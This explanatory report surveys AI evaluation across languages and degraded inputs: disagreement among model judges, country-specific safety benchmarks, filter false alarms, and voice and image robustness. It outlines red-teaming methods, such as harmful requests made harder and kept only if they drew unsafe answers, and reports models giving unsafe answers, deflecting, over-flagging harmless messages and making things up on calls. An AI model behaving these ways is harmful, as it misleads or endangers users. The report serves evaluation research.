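The ranges cover the six languages. Agreement on violence was moderate, with the lowest alpha in Telugu, but agreement on advice was no better than chance in any language. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected most of the advice as unsafe for a model to give, while the other judges accepted most of it. A majority vote would override Haiku's judgment without settling whether it was correct.

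Consistent labels can also be misleading. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini gave all its own advice answers the same safety label in every language, presumably "safe". A judge that labels every answer safe is consistent but misses all the unsafe ones. Other judges gave different labels after an answer was translated. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled one Hindi answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but labelled the English original safe even though it lacked them too.

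The study had no human labels, so it shows how much the judges disagreed but not which of them were right.

### Many studies check the judge only in English

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual work or in languages with little digital text. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with people or a trusted answer key in at least one language. They sometimes made this check in the language where it was least necessary. For example, one team built a judge for dialogues in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English.

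Eight papers reported no such comparison, and three of those judged answers in low-resource languages such as Nepali and Yoruba. Ten of the 33 used only GPT models as judges, so a bias shared by those models could affect all ten.

The review cites a 2025 study by Fu and Liu that tested judges' consistency across 25 languages. The judges averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels. Consistency was worst in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor more multilingual training reliably improved it. Another study found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than human raters when those raters disagreed, especially in low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. A judge with this bias may make the gap between English and Nepali performance look smaller than it is.

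The review recommends checking the judge in every target language and having people score at least a small subset of the answers. Researchers should also say who those people are and whether they know the dialect and the subject. The review advises against using a model judge where a simpler measure works as well, such as exact match for a short factual answer.

### What the institutes' 2026 guidance asks for

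The institutes' network turned some of these lessons into general guidance in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026). It asks evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate the scoring, because automation can skew a test towards whatever a machine can score easily. It also advises evaluators who use a model judge to compare it with human judgments on a representative sample and check it for bias.

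The guidance also suggests using several judges or scoring guides, measuring how well they agree, and considering prediction-powered inference. Evaluators should keep the judge's full logs as well as the tested model's answers. Without the judge's logs, no one could have discovered that the French judge had overlooked "Delta012".

According to the guidance, evaluators comparing models should always use the same scoring criteria and the same judge. They may use different prompts for different models to find out the best each can do, but they should then adjust the prompts on one set of questions and report results on another.

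A comparison between languages can be unfair even when the same judge scores both. In the worked example, using one judge for both languages still reduced a 10-point gap to 3.5 points. The guidance sets no maximum error rate for judges and contains no instruction to check them separately in each language. An evaluator could validate a judge on a mostly English sample and miss its errors in Telugu.

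The guidance excludes tests of safeguards, so it wouldn't formally cover a repeat of the joint test. For a repeat, Vij and colleagues recommend running the test several times, using more annotators, and hiding the judge's decision from them. They also suggest trying the judge's instructions in different languages, automatically sending borderline answers to people, and adapting the prompts to each country's culture.

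## Testing safety against a country's own harms and taboos

The institutes in the joint test translated their prompts from English, which can leave out harms specific to one country. Many South Korean tenants, for example, pay their landlord a large lump-sum deposit, called *jeonse*, instead of monthly rent, and fraudsters have exploited this arrangement.

Other answers do harm only because of where the user lives. For example, a model that recommends chrysanthemums as a thank-you present gives poor advice in France, where the flowers signify death.

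Researchers from Microsoft, BMW, South Korea's AI safety institute and other organisations built *XL-SafetyBench* to test for both problems. It has 450 harmful requests and 100 everyday scenarios for each of ten countries: the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The benchmark uses one language for each country, which for India is Hindi.

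### From a local harm to a test item

The harmful requests fall into five categories, including crime, self-harm and political misinformation. Each category has five topics shared across countries and five specific to one country. A model with web search looked through each country's laws, scandals and social problems to find the local topics. A second model screened its suggestions, and two native speakers independently rated those that passed.

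Topics with the same English name can differ between countries. Abuse of migrant workers is on both the Korean and Emirati lists, but the Korean requests concern a state permit system for farm and factory workers, while the Emirati requests concern *kafala*, a sponsorship system that covers many domestic workers from South Asia.

Models then wrote requests in the local language, with local banks, apps and slang, and the native speakers chose three for each topic. An automated process turned each of these 150 requests into three harder versions, keeping only versions that had already drawn an unsafe answer from one of three other models.

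The everyday scenarios cover 20 taboos per country, with five scenarios per taboo. In Turkey, for example, people consider it disrespectful to throw bread away. A user might ask for a cleaning plan after a family dinner and mention in passing that the leftover bread will go in the bin. A model can write an otherwise good plan that doesn't address the taboo.

### What the three rates count

- **Unsafe rate:** the share of harmful requests that the model answers with harmful information or with partial guidance towards it. The researchers call this the attack success rate.
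- **Non-engagement rate:** the share of harmful requests that get an irrelevant or incoherent reply. Their name for it is the neutral-safe rate.
- **Taboo recognition rate:** the share of everyday scenarios in which the model explicitly points out the taboo, counting only relevant answers. They call it the cultural sensitivity rate.

Subtracting the first two rates from 100% gives the share of requests that the model understood and refused. If a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of requests and incoherent answers to 50%, it understood and refused only 30%, but a test that counted only unsafe answers would make it look 80% safe.

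### How the leading models did

| Model | Unsafe rate, average | Lowest and highest country | Taboo recognition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8% | 0.4% (US, Indonesia) to 9.1% (UAE) | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 1.8% (India) to 21.1% (UAE) | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.1% | 7.1% (US) to 40.4% (UAE) | 60.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6% | 3.1% (US) to 48.2% (Spain) | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 30.4% (US) to 78.4% (UAE) | 76.1% |
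| GPT-5.4 | 47.1% | 33.8% (Turkey) to 63.8% (UAE) | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 29.1% (US) to 80.0% (UAE) | 63.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 59.2% | 37.3% (US) to 84.7% (UAE) | 42.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 68.7% (UAE) to 97.8% (South Korea) | 11.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8% | 96.7% (Indonesia) to 100% (Japan) | 13.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave unsafe answers more than twice as often in the UAE as in the United States, so a single average would hide most of what a buyer in the UAE needs to know. It recognised 81% of the Emirati taboos, so ignorance of local customs doesn't seem to be the cause.

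The difference between countries may partly come from the requests, since each country has its own set. Seven of the ten models did worst on the Emirati set, so it may be harder. But Llama 4 Maverick did better on that set than on any other, so the difficulty varies by model. Because each country's requests are in only one language, the results also can't separate the effect of Arabic from that of Emirati subject matter.

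Most of the models can recognise far more taboos than they mention. When the researchers asked about each taboo in a short, direct question, the ten models recognised 83.2% on average, compared with 49.9% in the scenarios. Grok 4.20 fell from 83.9% to 25.4%, while GPT-5.4 started at nearly the same level and fell only to 64.4%. Direct questions alone would not have shown this difference between the two models. The drop doesn't come only from the taboo being harder to spot, because the scenarios are also longer and set the model a different task.

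### Are local harms harder to refuse?

The case for writing local requests would be stronger if models handled them worse than other requests, but the evidence for that is mixed. In *XL-SafetyBench*, models gave unsafe answers to 45.3% of requests on country-specific topics and 44.2% of those on topics shared across countries. The researchers point out that the shared topics also included local details, which would shrink the difference.

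*ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng et al., 2026) found that prompts about Thai culture consistently drew more unsafe answers than general prompts in Thai. However, the general prompts were mostly translations of a published English test, which developers may already have used in training. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li et al., 2026) compared faithful translations of harmful requests into African languages with versions of the same requests that were moved to African settings before translation. Models refused the relocated versions less often, though these also contained more detail.

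A local test would be worth having even if the rates were identical, because nobody would know how a model responds to *jeonse* requests without testing it on them.

### Refusing and failing to engage

Some answers are harmless only because the model can't do the task, like the off-topic Telugu answers in the joint test. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1-8B reproduces English song lyrics on request but doesn't write Yoruba well enough to do the same.

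*XL-SafetyBench* found the same problem when it tested 27 local models built or adapted for their country's language, three from each country except the United States. Only seven had an unsafe rate below 35%, and four of those gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers than refusals.

The table shows six of the local models. The last column, calculated from the published rates, leaves out the answers that didn't engage with the request.

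| Model | Unsafe | Irrelevant or incoherent | Refused | Unsafe share of answers that engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM (France) | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% | 22% |
| Teuken-7B (Germany) | 17.6% | 54.4% | 28.0% | 39% |
| Kumru-2B (Turkey) | 17.6% | 44.7% | 37.7% | 32% |
| Param2-17B (India) | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% | 89% |
| Sarvam-105B (India) | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% | 35% |
| EXAONE-236B (South Korea) | 45.6% | 3.6% | 50.8% | 47% |

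Param2-17B had the lower unsafe rate of the two Indian models, but it almost never refused, and when it did engage, its answer was nearly always unsafe. If its developers improved only its Hindi, it could become much more dangerous.

Across all 27 local models, the correlation between the unsafe rate and the non-engagement rate was −0.81. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because no answer can count towards both rates. A model that gives incoherent replies to 70% of requests can't give unsafe ones to more than 30%. Global-MMLU provides stronger evidence. CroissantLLM scored 21.6% on it and Kumru-2B 23.1%, no better than guessing, so these two probably understood little of the requests. CroissantLLM also failed to process 100 of its 450 requests, mostly because they were too long, and the researchers left those out of its rates.

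Local models did badly on taboos too. The best of them, EXAONE-236B, recognised 30% of the Korean taboos, while GPT-5.4 recognised 75%. General ability doesn't explain such gaps. Another Korean model, A.X-K1, came within about two points of GPT-5.4 on Korean knowledge questions but recognised only 7% of the taboos and gave unsafe answers twice as often.

Akinode and colleagues also found non-engagement in a well-known general model. They labelled each answer as unsafe, refused or deflected, where a deflected answer is neither helpful nor an explicit refusal. GPT-3.5 refused 56% of harmful requests in English but 18% in seven African languages, while deflections rose from 4% to 44%. The rate of unsafe answers was similar, at about 40% in English and 38% in the African languages, so comparing that rate alone would miss the change.

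A model can also deflect a request it understands. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of the requests in English, which it certainly understands. Some of its deflections may have been harmless replies to a safer version of the question. Deflections are easier to interpret alongside responses to harmless requests on similar subjects, which Akinode and colleagues also included. If a model answers those sensibly in Hausa, it probably understood the harmful ones too.

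*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) reported the problem in ten African languages and named it "incidental non-assistance". A model judge scored language quality separately from safety. Llama 3.1-8B scored 8 out of 100 for language quality in the African languages and 74 in English. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much stronger model, scored 86 and 99 for language quality, and 97 and 99 for safety. Garbled answers therefore mislead testers mostly about weaker models.

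There is also evidence that models can be safer outside English even when they understand the request. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations on translated harmful requests in ten languages, and 22 were least safe in English. Sixteen of the 22 were versions of Grok, so the finding is about a few model families. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The team suspected that Grok had misunderstood some requests, but another model that checked for this found it in only 2.2% of Grok's answers. Removing those answers changed the unsafe rate by less than one percentage point.

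### Weak points in the design

*XL-SafetyBench* was built largely using models, some from the same families as the models it tests. The harder versions of the requests had to succeed against two OpenAI models or one Google model. OpenAI's and Google's models had unsafe rates of 43% to 59%, while Anthropic's had 3% and 6%. Related models may share weaknesses, so this selection could exaggerate Anthropic's lead. It can't fully explain the lead, because Llama and Mistral also did far worse than Anthropic's models, even though no model from Meta or Mistral was used to select the requests.

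Selecting requests that have already worked also raises the rates overall. The 44.8% average across the ten leading models is useful for comparing them, but it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would get an unsafe answer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the everyday scenarios and came second at recognising the taboos in them. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each taboo was hidden well enough, and a larger Gemini model came first. Neither result proves an unfair advantage, but repeating the test with scenarios written by people would help to rule one out. The taboos came from a model's web searches, so customs that nobody has described online are probably missing.

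The two native speakers for each country had lived there for at least 15 years and had at least a bachelor's degree. Half of the 20 were also co-authors of the paper. The speakers agreed on more than 92% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a request sounded natural, but only moderately on how offensive a taboo was (a weighted kappa of about 0.5). The researchers discarded any item that either speaker considered invalid. This removes mistakes, but two Hindi speakers can't represent all of India, for example, so it may also remove customs that matter only in some regions or generations.

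Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) handled disagreement differently in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a test for seven Southeast Asian countries. Four people labelled each request for local content, and cases without a clear majority got the label "sensitive". People disagreed, for example, about criticism of Thailand's royal family. Because the safety filters they tested can only output "safe" or "harmful", the researchers counted sensitive requests as safe and sensitive answers as harmful.

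The law can also limit which test prompts researchers publish. Ukarapol and colleagues released 1,889 of their 1,954 Thai prompts and withheld those about the monarchy to comply with Thai regulations. Outside researchers therefore can't check the results on one of the country's most sensitive subjects.

The scoring may also miss models that avoid a taboo without mentioning it, because the judge's instructions require the model to recognise and flag the taboo explicitly. If a French user plans to buy chrysanthemums and the model puts roses on the shopping list without comment, it has prevented the mistake but probably gets no credit. The people who checked the judge had instructions that let them count indirect signs of awareness, and they still agreed with it on 87.6% of answers, so indirect hints can't have affected many scores. But neither set of instructions clearly covers an unexplained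 substitution.

The benchmark doesn't penalise unnecessary warnings or refusals either, because every scenario in one half contains a taboo and every request in the other half is harmful. A model that attached a long list of local customs to every answer could get a high recognition rate, and one that refused everything would have an unsafe rate of zero, though both would be tiresome to use.

### False alarms in Singapore

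Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, helped build RabakBench, a local safety test that includes harmless messages (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *Lost in Localization*). It has 1,341 messages in Singlish, the local creole based on English, with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. It tests safety filters, which are separate programs that screen messages for harmful content. Many chatbots use such a filter alongside the model's own training.

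Singlish speakers commonly express frustration by talking about jumping onto the track of the MRT, Singapore's metro, but most of the 13 filters tested flagged this expression as a serious risk of self-harm. A chatbot with such a filter might respond to a complaint about homework with a suicide hotline number.

The filters also missed real harm, and some failed almost completely in one language. A filter's F1 score reflects both the share of harmful messages it flags and the share of its flagged messages that are harmful. WildGuard, a freely available filter, scored 78.9 out of 100 in Singlish and 2.3 in Tamil. Qwen3Guard scored between 79 and 84 in all four languages, so a filter can do well in each of them.

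F1 scores measure false alarms poorly on this test because about 77% of the messages are harmful. A filter that flagged every message would score about 87, higher than the best average of 82.3. For a service whose users mostly write harmless messages, the share of harmless messages that the filter blocks would be more informative.

### Chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks

The tests so far cover harms such as fraud, hate speech and self-harm. Developers also test, mostly in English, whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. The Frontier Model Forum argued in its July 2026 brief that testing mostly in English leaves dangerous gaps. Its executive director lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in *Meserole CIP AI Security Landscape Testimony* (Meserole, 2026).

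Attackers don't all use English, and a model that refuses a request in English may not refuse it in another language. Technical knowledge is also spread across languages, so a test in English may underestimate what a model can find in, say, Russian or Chinese sources. The same answer can also be more dangerous in one country than another. For example, instructions that are of little use elsewhere might help an attacker in a country with weak controls on biological materials.

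The brief therefore recommends measuring *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. This requires a separate baseline for each language, because a web search in Swahili can turn up different information from one in English. Suppose people working in one language complete 10% of a test task with web search alone and 30% with a model, while English speakers complete 35% and 45%. The model adds 20 points in the first language and only 10 in English, but a test without baselines would make English look like the greater concern because its users complete more of the task with the model.

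A brief from the Frontier Model Forum suggests sorting languages into three tiers, which would get full testing, basic testing and a minimum safety check. Tests of deliberate misuse should cover more languages than tests of ordinary use, because an attacker can choose whichever language has the weakest protection. The brief also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, so that if a harmful answer gets through in Tamil, the developer knows whether to fix the model's training or the filter.

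The brief recommends validating model judges separately for each language and cultural context, a step missing from the institutes' guidance of the same month. It also calls for question writers and graders who combine native fluency with expertise in the risk. For many languages, few people have both. Export-control law may also limit who can see the questions, and each extra translator or translation service adds another way for dangerous details to leak. The brief recommends keeping these tests private, which protects the details but leaves outsiders dependent on the results developers choose to publish.

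The case for wider testing is sound, but the brief contains no results showing how much more help models give with weapons or cyberattacks in languages other than English. It acknowledges that the effect of culture on these risks needs more research. It cites Zhang, Patel and colleagues for its claim that safety can get worse outside English, but their study also found the opposite in 22 of 61 configurations. These mixed results are still a reason to test in more languages, since developers can't assume that English is the safest or the most dangerous. The brief sets no deadline for this testing and no score that models must reach.

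## Noisy speech, poor images and imperfect text

The knowledge and safety tests described so far mostly gave models clean, typed text. A user who talks over a television, photographs a form in bad light or misspells a medicine is harder to understand, even if the correct answer is the same.

### How to build a degraded test

The usual method comes from image recognition. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a standard set of test pictures with everyday faults such as noise, blur and fog added by software. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose common faults rather than ones an attacker designs to do the most damage.

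A tester takes a clean item with a known answer, adds one named fault at a set strength and leaves the question and answer key unchanged. The same model answers both versions, and the loss is its clean accuracy minus its degraded accuracy. If a model answers 88% of questions correctly with clean images and 80% with blurred ones, the loss is 8 percentage points.

Keeping the answer key makes sense only if the degraded input still contains the answer. Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress*, give the example of a spoken delivery request. If noise makes the street number hard to hear, the right address stays the same. If a dropout removes the number, the agent should ask for it. Added sound can also change the answer, as when a second voice joins a recording and the question is how many people are speaking.

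### Simulated phone calls in τ-Voice

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 customer service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. The agent talks to a caller and uses tools to look up and change records. It passes if the records end up correct and it has told the caller what the task requires.

The caller is software too. GPT-4.1 decides what to say from a script of facts, and a speech generator reads it aloud. The team ran every task under two conditions:

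| | Clean | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| **Voices** | Two American speakers | A woman in her eighties and speakers from Dhaka, Sichuan, Senegal and Maharashtra |
| **Background** | None | Conversation, television news or traffic, with a burst such as a dog bark or car horn about once a minute |
| **Phone line** | Ordinary phone compression | The same compression, with brief dropouts and muffled speech |
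| **Conversation** | The caller waits for a turn | The caller interrupts, says "mm-hmm", coughs and speaks to other people |

xAI's agent completed 51% of tasks with clean audio and 38% under realistic conditions. OpenAI's fell from 49% to 35%, and Google's from 31% to 26%. GPT-5, which worked in text and reasoned before answering, completed 85%.

The gap between GPT-5's 85% in text and the best voice agent's 51% doesn't measure the effect of speech, because GPT-5 is a different model and reasons before answering. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, completed 54% of tasks in text, only 3 points more than the best voice agent. The loss from degraded conditions is the drop from clean to realistic calls, which was 5 points for Google's agent and 12 to 14 for the other two. All three agents came out between December 2025 and February 2026.

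The team also added the faults separately to the 114 shop tasks:

| Shop tasks completed | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| **Noise and a poor line** | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| **Accents** | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| **Interruptions, coughs and asides** | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| **Everything together** | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Interruptions probably didn't help xAI's agent, since a 4-point gain on 114 tasks could easily be chance. Accents lowered xAI's score by 18 points and Google's by 1, while interruptions hurt Google's agent most. A buyer who tested only with background noise would have missed both problems.

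Completion rates also don't measure how unpleasant a call can be. OpenAI's agent replied to nearly every user turn, but it also reacted to almost every cough, "mm-hmm" and remark meant for someone else. xAI's agent had the highest completion rate but interrupted callers about 84 times per 100 turns.

### From a misheard name to a failed task

In one τ-Voice call, a customer named Mei Patel wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct her address. The agent searches for her account using an email address she never gave and doesn't find it. She doesn't remember her email, so she starts to spell her name. The agent interrupts after "M, E, I" and again after the "P" of Patel. She spells the rest and gives her postcode, and the agent finds the account.

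Many calls went wrong at this point. If the agent gets one letter wrong, the search finds no customer and the shop's rules prevent the agent from changing any order, even if it understands everything the caller says about the puzzle. Ray and colleagues found that agents misheard names and emails even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and that some agents stopped responding after several failed searches.

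Two people reviewed 48 failed calls on tasks that most of the agents had managed with clean audio. They attributed 16 failures to mishearing, 16 to faulty reasoning and 6 to the agent making something up. They attributed another 5, about a tenth of the total, to the simulated caller, which is part of the benchmark.

A misheard address can do more harm than a misheard name because nothing stops the agent from acting on it. In the delivery example from Ivry and colleagues, the user asks for a parcel to go to fifteen Oak Street and the agent hears "fifty". Both are plausible addresses, so the order goes through and the parcel arrives at the wrong house. The agent could have prevented this by asking the user to confirm the number.

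Their scoring rules therefore count wrong actions as well as the final result. An agent that sends the parcel to number 50, then cancels and reorders correctly, reaches the goal but fails the test. An agent that never heard the number and correctly guesses "fifteen" also fails.

### A television does more harm than traffic

*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 voice systems on 100 simulated calls to an electricity company. Each caller made two to four requests, such as paying a bill and switching to paperless billing. Every system attempted each call three times, with a different background each time.

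| Background | Calls completed |
|---|---|
| **None** | 38.7% |
| **Street noise** | 41.4% |
| **Café chatter** | 27.4% |
| **Television** | 8.6% |

Each figure covers roughly 950 calls, so the small gain with street noise is within the range of chance, but the television result is far outside it. Loudness doesn't explain the difference, because the team set all three recordings to the same low average level.

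The television was playing technology news, and the agents mistook the presenter for the caller. They answered the broadcast or stopped mid-reply as if interrupted. Traffic noise contains no words to answer, and individual words in café chatter are probably harder to make out.

Settings explain some of the poor performance. The team ran OpenAI's Realtime models without noise reduction and turned off noise removal in Vapi, another system. Nine of the 14 systems completed fewer than 5% of the calls with a television in the background, while Grok Voice and GPT-Live performed best. The result of a "background noise" test would vary greatly depending on whether the tester chose street or television noise.

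A tester who relied on the caller's judgment would have missed many failures. The simulated caller judged its goal met in 2,072 calls, but 54.2% of those had failed. A caller who hears "your payment is recorded" can't see that the agent recorded the wrong amount or didn't record the payment.

*RSA-Bench* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) mixed speech with sounds from four settings and also found large differences between kinds of noise. Qwen3-Omni, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 91% of spoken arithmetic problems in clean audio. With three added sounds, it solved 72% in a classroom, 44% on a farm, 29% in a storm and 18% outdoors with children playing. The paper attributes the outdoor result to voice-like sounds such as laughter. The scenes also differ in how continuous the noise is, since a ticking clock or a keyboard leaves gaps in which a model can hear the speech.

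### Why noise removal can make things worse

An obvious remedy is to clean the audio before the model processes it. Zhang and colleagues tried four noise-removal programs, and the table shows the results for Qwen2-Audio, an older Alibaba model, with four classroom sounds. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, so it can exceed 100% if a model adds enough words.

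| Audio | Word error rate | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | 3.5% | 66% |
| **Noisy** | 14.6% | 26% |
| **Noisy, after noise removal** | 31% to 56% | 4% to 18% |

All four programs made both results worse. Noise and speech overlap, so a program that removes noise also removes parts of the speech, such as a faint consonant, and leaves distortions behind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's training data included plenty of ordinary noise but little audio with these distortions. They didn't test that explanation directly.

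Noise removal helped in a few cases. With one classroom sound, the noise remover DeepFilterNet raised the model's score on questions about spoken passages from 78.7 to 81.3. A newer model trained together with its noise remover might do better than this pairing of separate products.

General noise-removal software may not help with a television, since it is designed to preserve speech. Ivry and colleagues suggest adding software that picks out one speaker's voice, then running the same clean and noisy recordings with it on and off. They also suggest measuring the extra delay, because a slower reply can spoil a phone call too.

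### Accents and mixed languages

The 18 points that xAI's agent lost with accented callers may not all be due to accent. The speech generator followed written descriptions that also varied other traits. For example, the man from Dhaka was supposed to sound distracted and far away, and the woman from Sichuan spoke quickly. τ-Voice tested only English, so it can't show how an agent would handle regional accents in Hindi or Arabic.

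Generated voices can also be too easy to understand. *Back to Basics* (2026) compared real recordings of children with generated child voices reading the same words. The speech recogniser Whisper had a word error rate of 3.7% on the generated voices and 21.7% on the real ones. This may not hold for accents, but it is a good reason to record local speakers.

Many bilingual people switch languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. An office worker in Paris might use English for "ticket" or "VPN" and French for the rest. In *CoSE-E*, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) generated 1,212 spoken office requests that mixed English with Spanish, French, Canadian French, German or Mandarin. Eight speech recognition systems transcribed both these requests and single-language versions of them.

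The team counted word errors and had a language model use the transcript to answer three questions about each request. They then compared each system's results on speech that mixed two languages with its results in each language alone. They left out Whisper, which often translated the speech into English instead of transcribing it. Mixing languages significantly raised the word error rate in 63% of these comparisons, but it significantly increased wrong answers in only 15%.

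When mixing languages did change an answer, the cause in 57% of cases was a wrongly transcribed ID, computer name, web address or email address. These errors matter because an IT agent can work around a wrong verb ending but needs the correct name to identify a computer. In one request, the systems transcribed the computer names host-2854 and host-1375 correctly in the English and French versions, but all of them got the names wrong in the mixed version.

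Ranking languages by word error rate can put them in the wrong order of difficulty. Mixed German had a higher word error rate than mixed French but led to fewer wrong answers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to errors in German word forms that rarely affected the important details.

*CS3-Bench* (2025) found much larger losses in models that listen and reply in speech. Six of the seven models it tested lost at least 30 percentage points on knowledge questions when the questions mixed Mandarin and English, whereas mixing made little difference to Mandarin results in CoSE-E. CoSE-E tests whether a transcript keeps the important details, while CS3-Bench tests the speech model's answer, so a model may misunderstand a mixed question even if a good speech recogniser could transcribe it. The CS3-Bench models are also at least a year old.

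CoSE-E covers neither Hindi–English nor Arabic–English, and its generated speech has no background noise. *AfriSwitch* (2026) extends this kind of testing to everyday mixed-language speech in Africa.

### Blurred, dark and compressed images

How bad an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it lowers a model's performance. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on images with 49 kinds of added fault. The losses below are for MMBench, a test of questions about pictures. They are averages across nine of the models, except in the last row.

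| Fault | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| **Strong darkening** | 1.6 |
| **Mild "glass" blur, which swaps nearby pixels** | 8.1 |
| **Inverted colours** | 10.1 |
| **Image flipped top to bottom** | 10.3 |
| **Strong resampling, a side effect of resizing** | Up to 34 in a single model |

Heavy compression usually did little harm. The researchers suspect that models tolerate compression and darkening because both leave shapes in place. Most of these models divide an image into small patches, and glass blur or resampling distorts the detail inside each patch. Resampling deserves attention because an app can do it without the user knowing, for example when resizing a photo before sending it to the model.

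Saxena and colleagues also removed the images to test how much the models relied on them. Accuracy fell by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with pictures. A small drop in accuracy from blur on MMMU-Pro may therefore mean only that models can answer many of the questions without the images.

Darkening an image with software imitates low light poorly, because a real camera also produces grain when it amplifies a faint signal. Strong grain lowered scores by 12.9 points for Google's Gemma model and 5.1 points for the Qwen models. *Quantifying the Effects of Image Degradation on LVLM Benchmark Results Systematically* (Urbanski and Peters, 2025) combined grain with darkening on images of 720 American university admission questions. The three models it tested, all from 2024, handled dark, grainy images better than blurred or tilted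 ones.

More recent figures from *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) fit this pattern. Accuracy on questions about photographs stayed between about 57% and 61% at every level of compression and underexposure, and fell to 55% with the strongest blur. Accuracy therefore changed little as the faults got stronger, but these figures don't establish how much accuracy a model loses when an image is degraded rather than clean.

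A photograph of a document can have several of these faults at once, such as a tilted page, a shadow and a blurred corner. *DocPTBench* (2025) reports that translation scores fell by 12% when models worked from photographed documents instead of digital ones. *CC-OCR V2* (2026) tested 17 models under varied lighting and capture methods, and models with similar overall accuracy often failed in different conditions. A clinic that photographs paper forms should compare models on photographs of its own forms, taken with its own phones.

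### Typos and missing words

Typed text can be faulty too, especially when the person typing is ill or in a hurry. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) tested three models on three tasks: identifying the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by disease and answering questions about patient notes. The faults were typos, missing words and words replaced by similar-sounding ones.

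The study compared 270 scores with the same model's score on the original text:

| Change from the original score | Number of scores |
|---|---|
| **Improved** | 38 |
| **Fell by less than 5%** | 113 |
| **Fell by 5% to 50%** | 104 |
| **Fell by more than half** | 15 |

In a breakdown of 72 scores by type of fault, missing words did the most harm. All four collapses among those scores came from missing words rather than typos or sound-alikes. A model can often work out that "diabtes" means diabetes, but a deleted word may leave no clue to what it was. One question was about how a drug affected a patient's "scleral icterus", a yellowing of the eyes. With "icterus" removed, the model had to guess which eye problem the patient had.

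The strength of the faults was often unrealistic. Joshi cites an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain a typo, but the mildest typo setting altered 10% of the characters and the strongest altered half. Ordinary spelling mistakes are probably less harmful than these results suggest. Missing information may be more harmful, because when a patient forgets to mention a medicine, nothing in the sentence shows that it was left out.

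Some of the improvements are also doubtful. The answer key classified an abstract about gallbladder cancer as a digestive disease, and a model that called it a tumour got no credit, although that answer was also reasonable. Garbling "carcinoma" and "cancer" hid the evidence for a tumour, so the model chose digestive disease and its score rose.

### Checking that people can still solve the item

A model's failure on a degraded item means little if nobody could have answered it. Testers can check this by putting the same question to people who have seen or heard only the degraded version. These people need to know the language and the local accent, since a listener from Delhi may struggle to understand a farmer from Bihar even in a clean recording. If most of them answer correctly, the tester can keep the answer key. Otherwise, the model should get credit for asking the user to repeat the question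 or send another photo.

In *Back to Basics*, people could still understand most of the speech that the recognisers got wrong, so the fault lay with the recognisers. People would probably understand less of the speech in RSA-Bench's heaviest setting, which adds four sounds, each with as much energy as the speech. Most models solved 5% or fewer of the outdoor arithmetic problems in that setting, but people might miss some of the numbers too.

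The check is limited because models can sometimes read what people can't. At the strongest blur Urbanski and Peters used, the exam text was practically illegible to people, but Gemini 1.5 Pro still did about as well on it as the two smaller models did on sharp text. The questions came from published exams, so Gemini may have recognised some of them from fragments. Blurring newly written questions would help rule this out.

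### Do artificial faults predict real ones?

Artificial faults let testers compare two versions of the same item, but the faults tend to be too simple. *Mega-ASR* (2026) notes that most noise tests for speech recognition add one effect at a time and produce word error rates of 4% to 10%. In real places, effects such as distance and echo in a church combine and can push the rate above 30%. The paper's simulator mixes seven effects, adjusted to match real recordings. Qwen3-ASR, a leading recogniser, had an average word error rate of 35% on the resulting speech.

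The choice of recordings can matter even more. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) looked for clips in which Whisper got stuck repeating itself or produced words when nobody was speaking. It found these failures in 54.7% of clips from a collection of YouTube videos with heavy background noise, but in only 0.01% of clips of carefully read speech. A test on read speech alone would have missed almost all of these failures, though neither figure predicts how often Whisper would fail for a farmer speaking into a phone.

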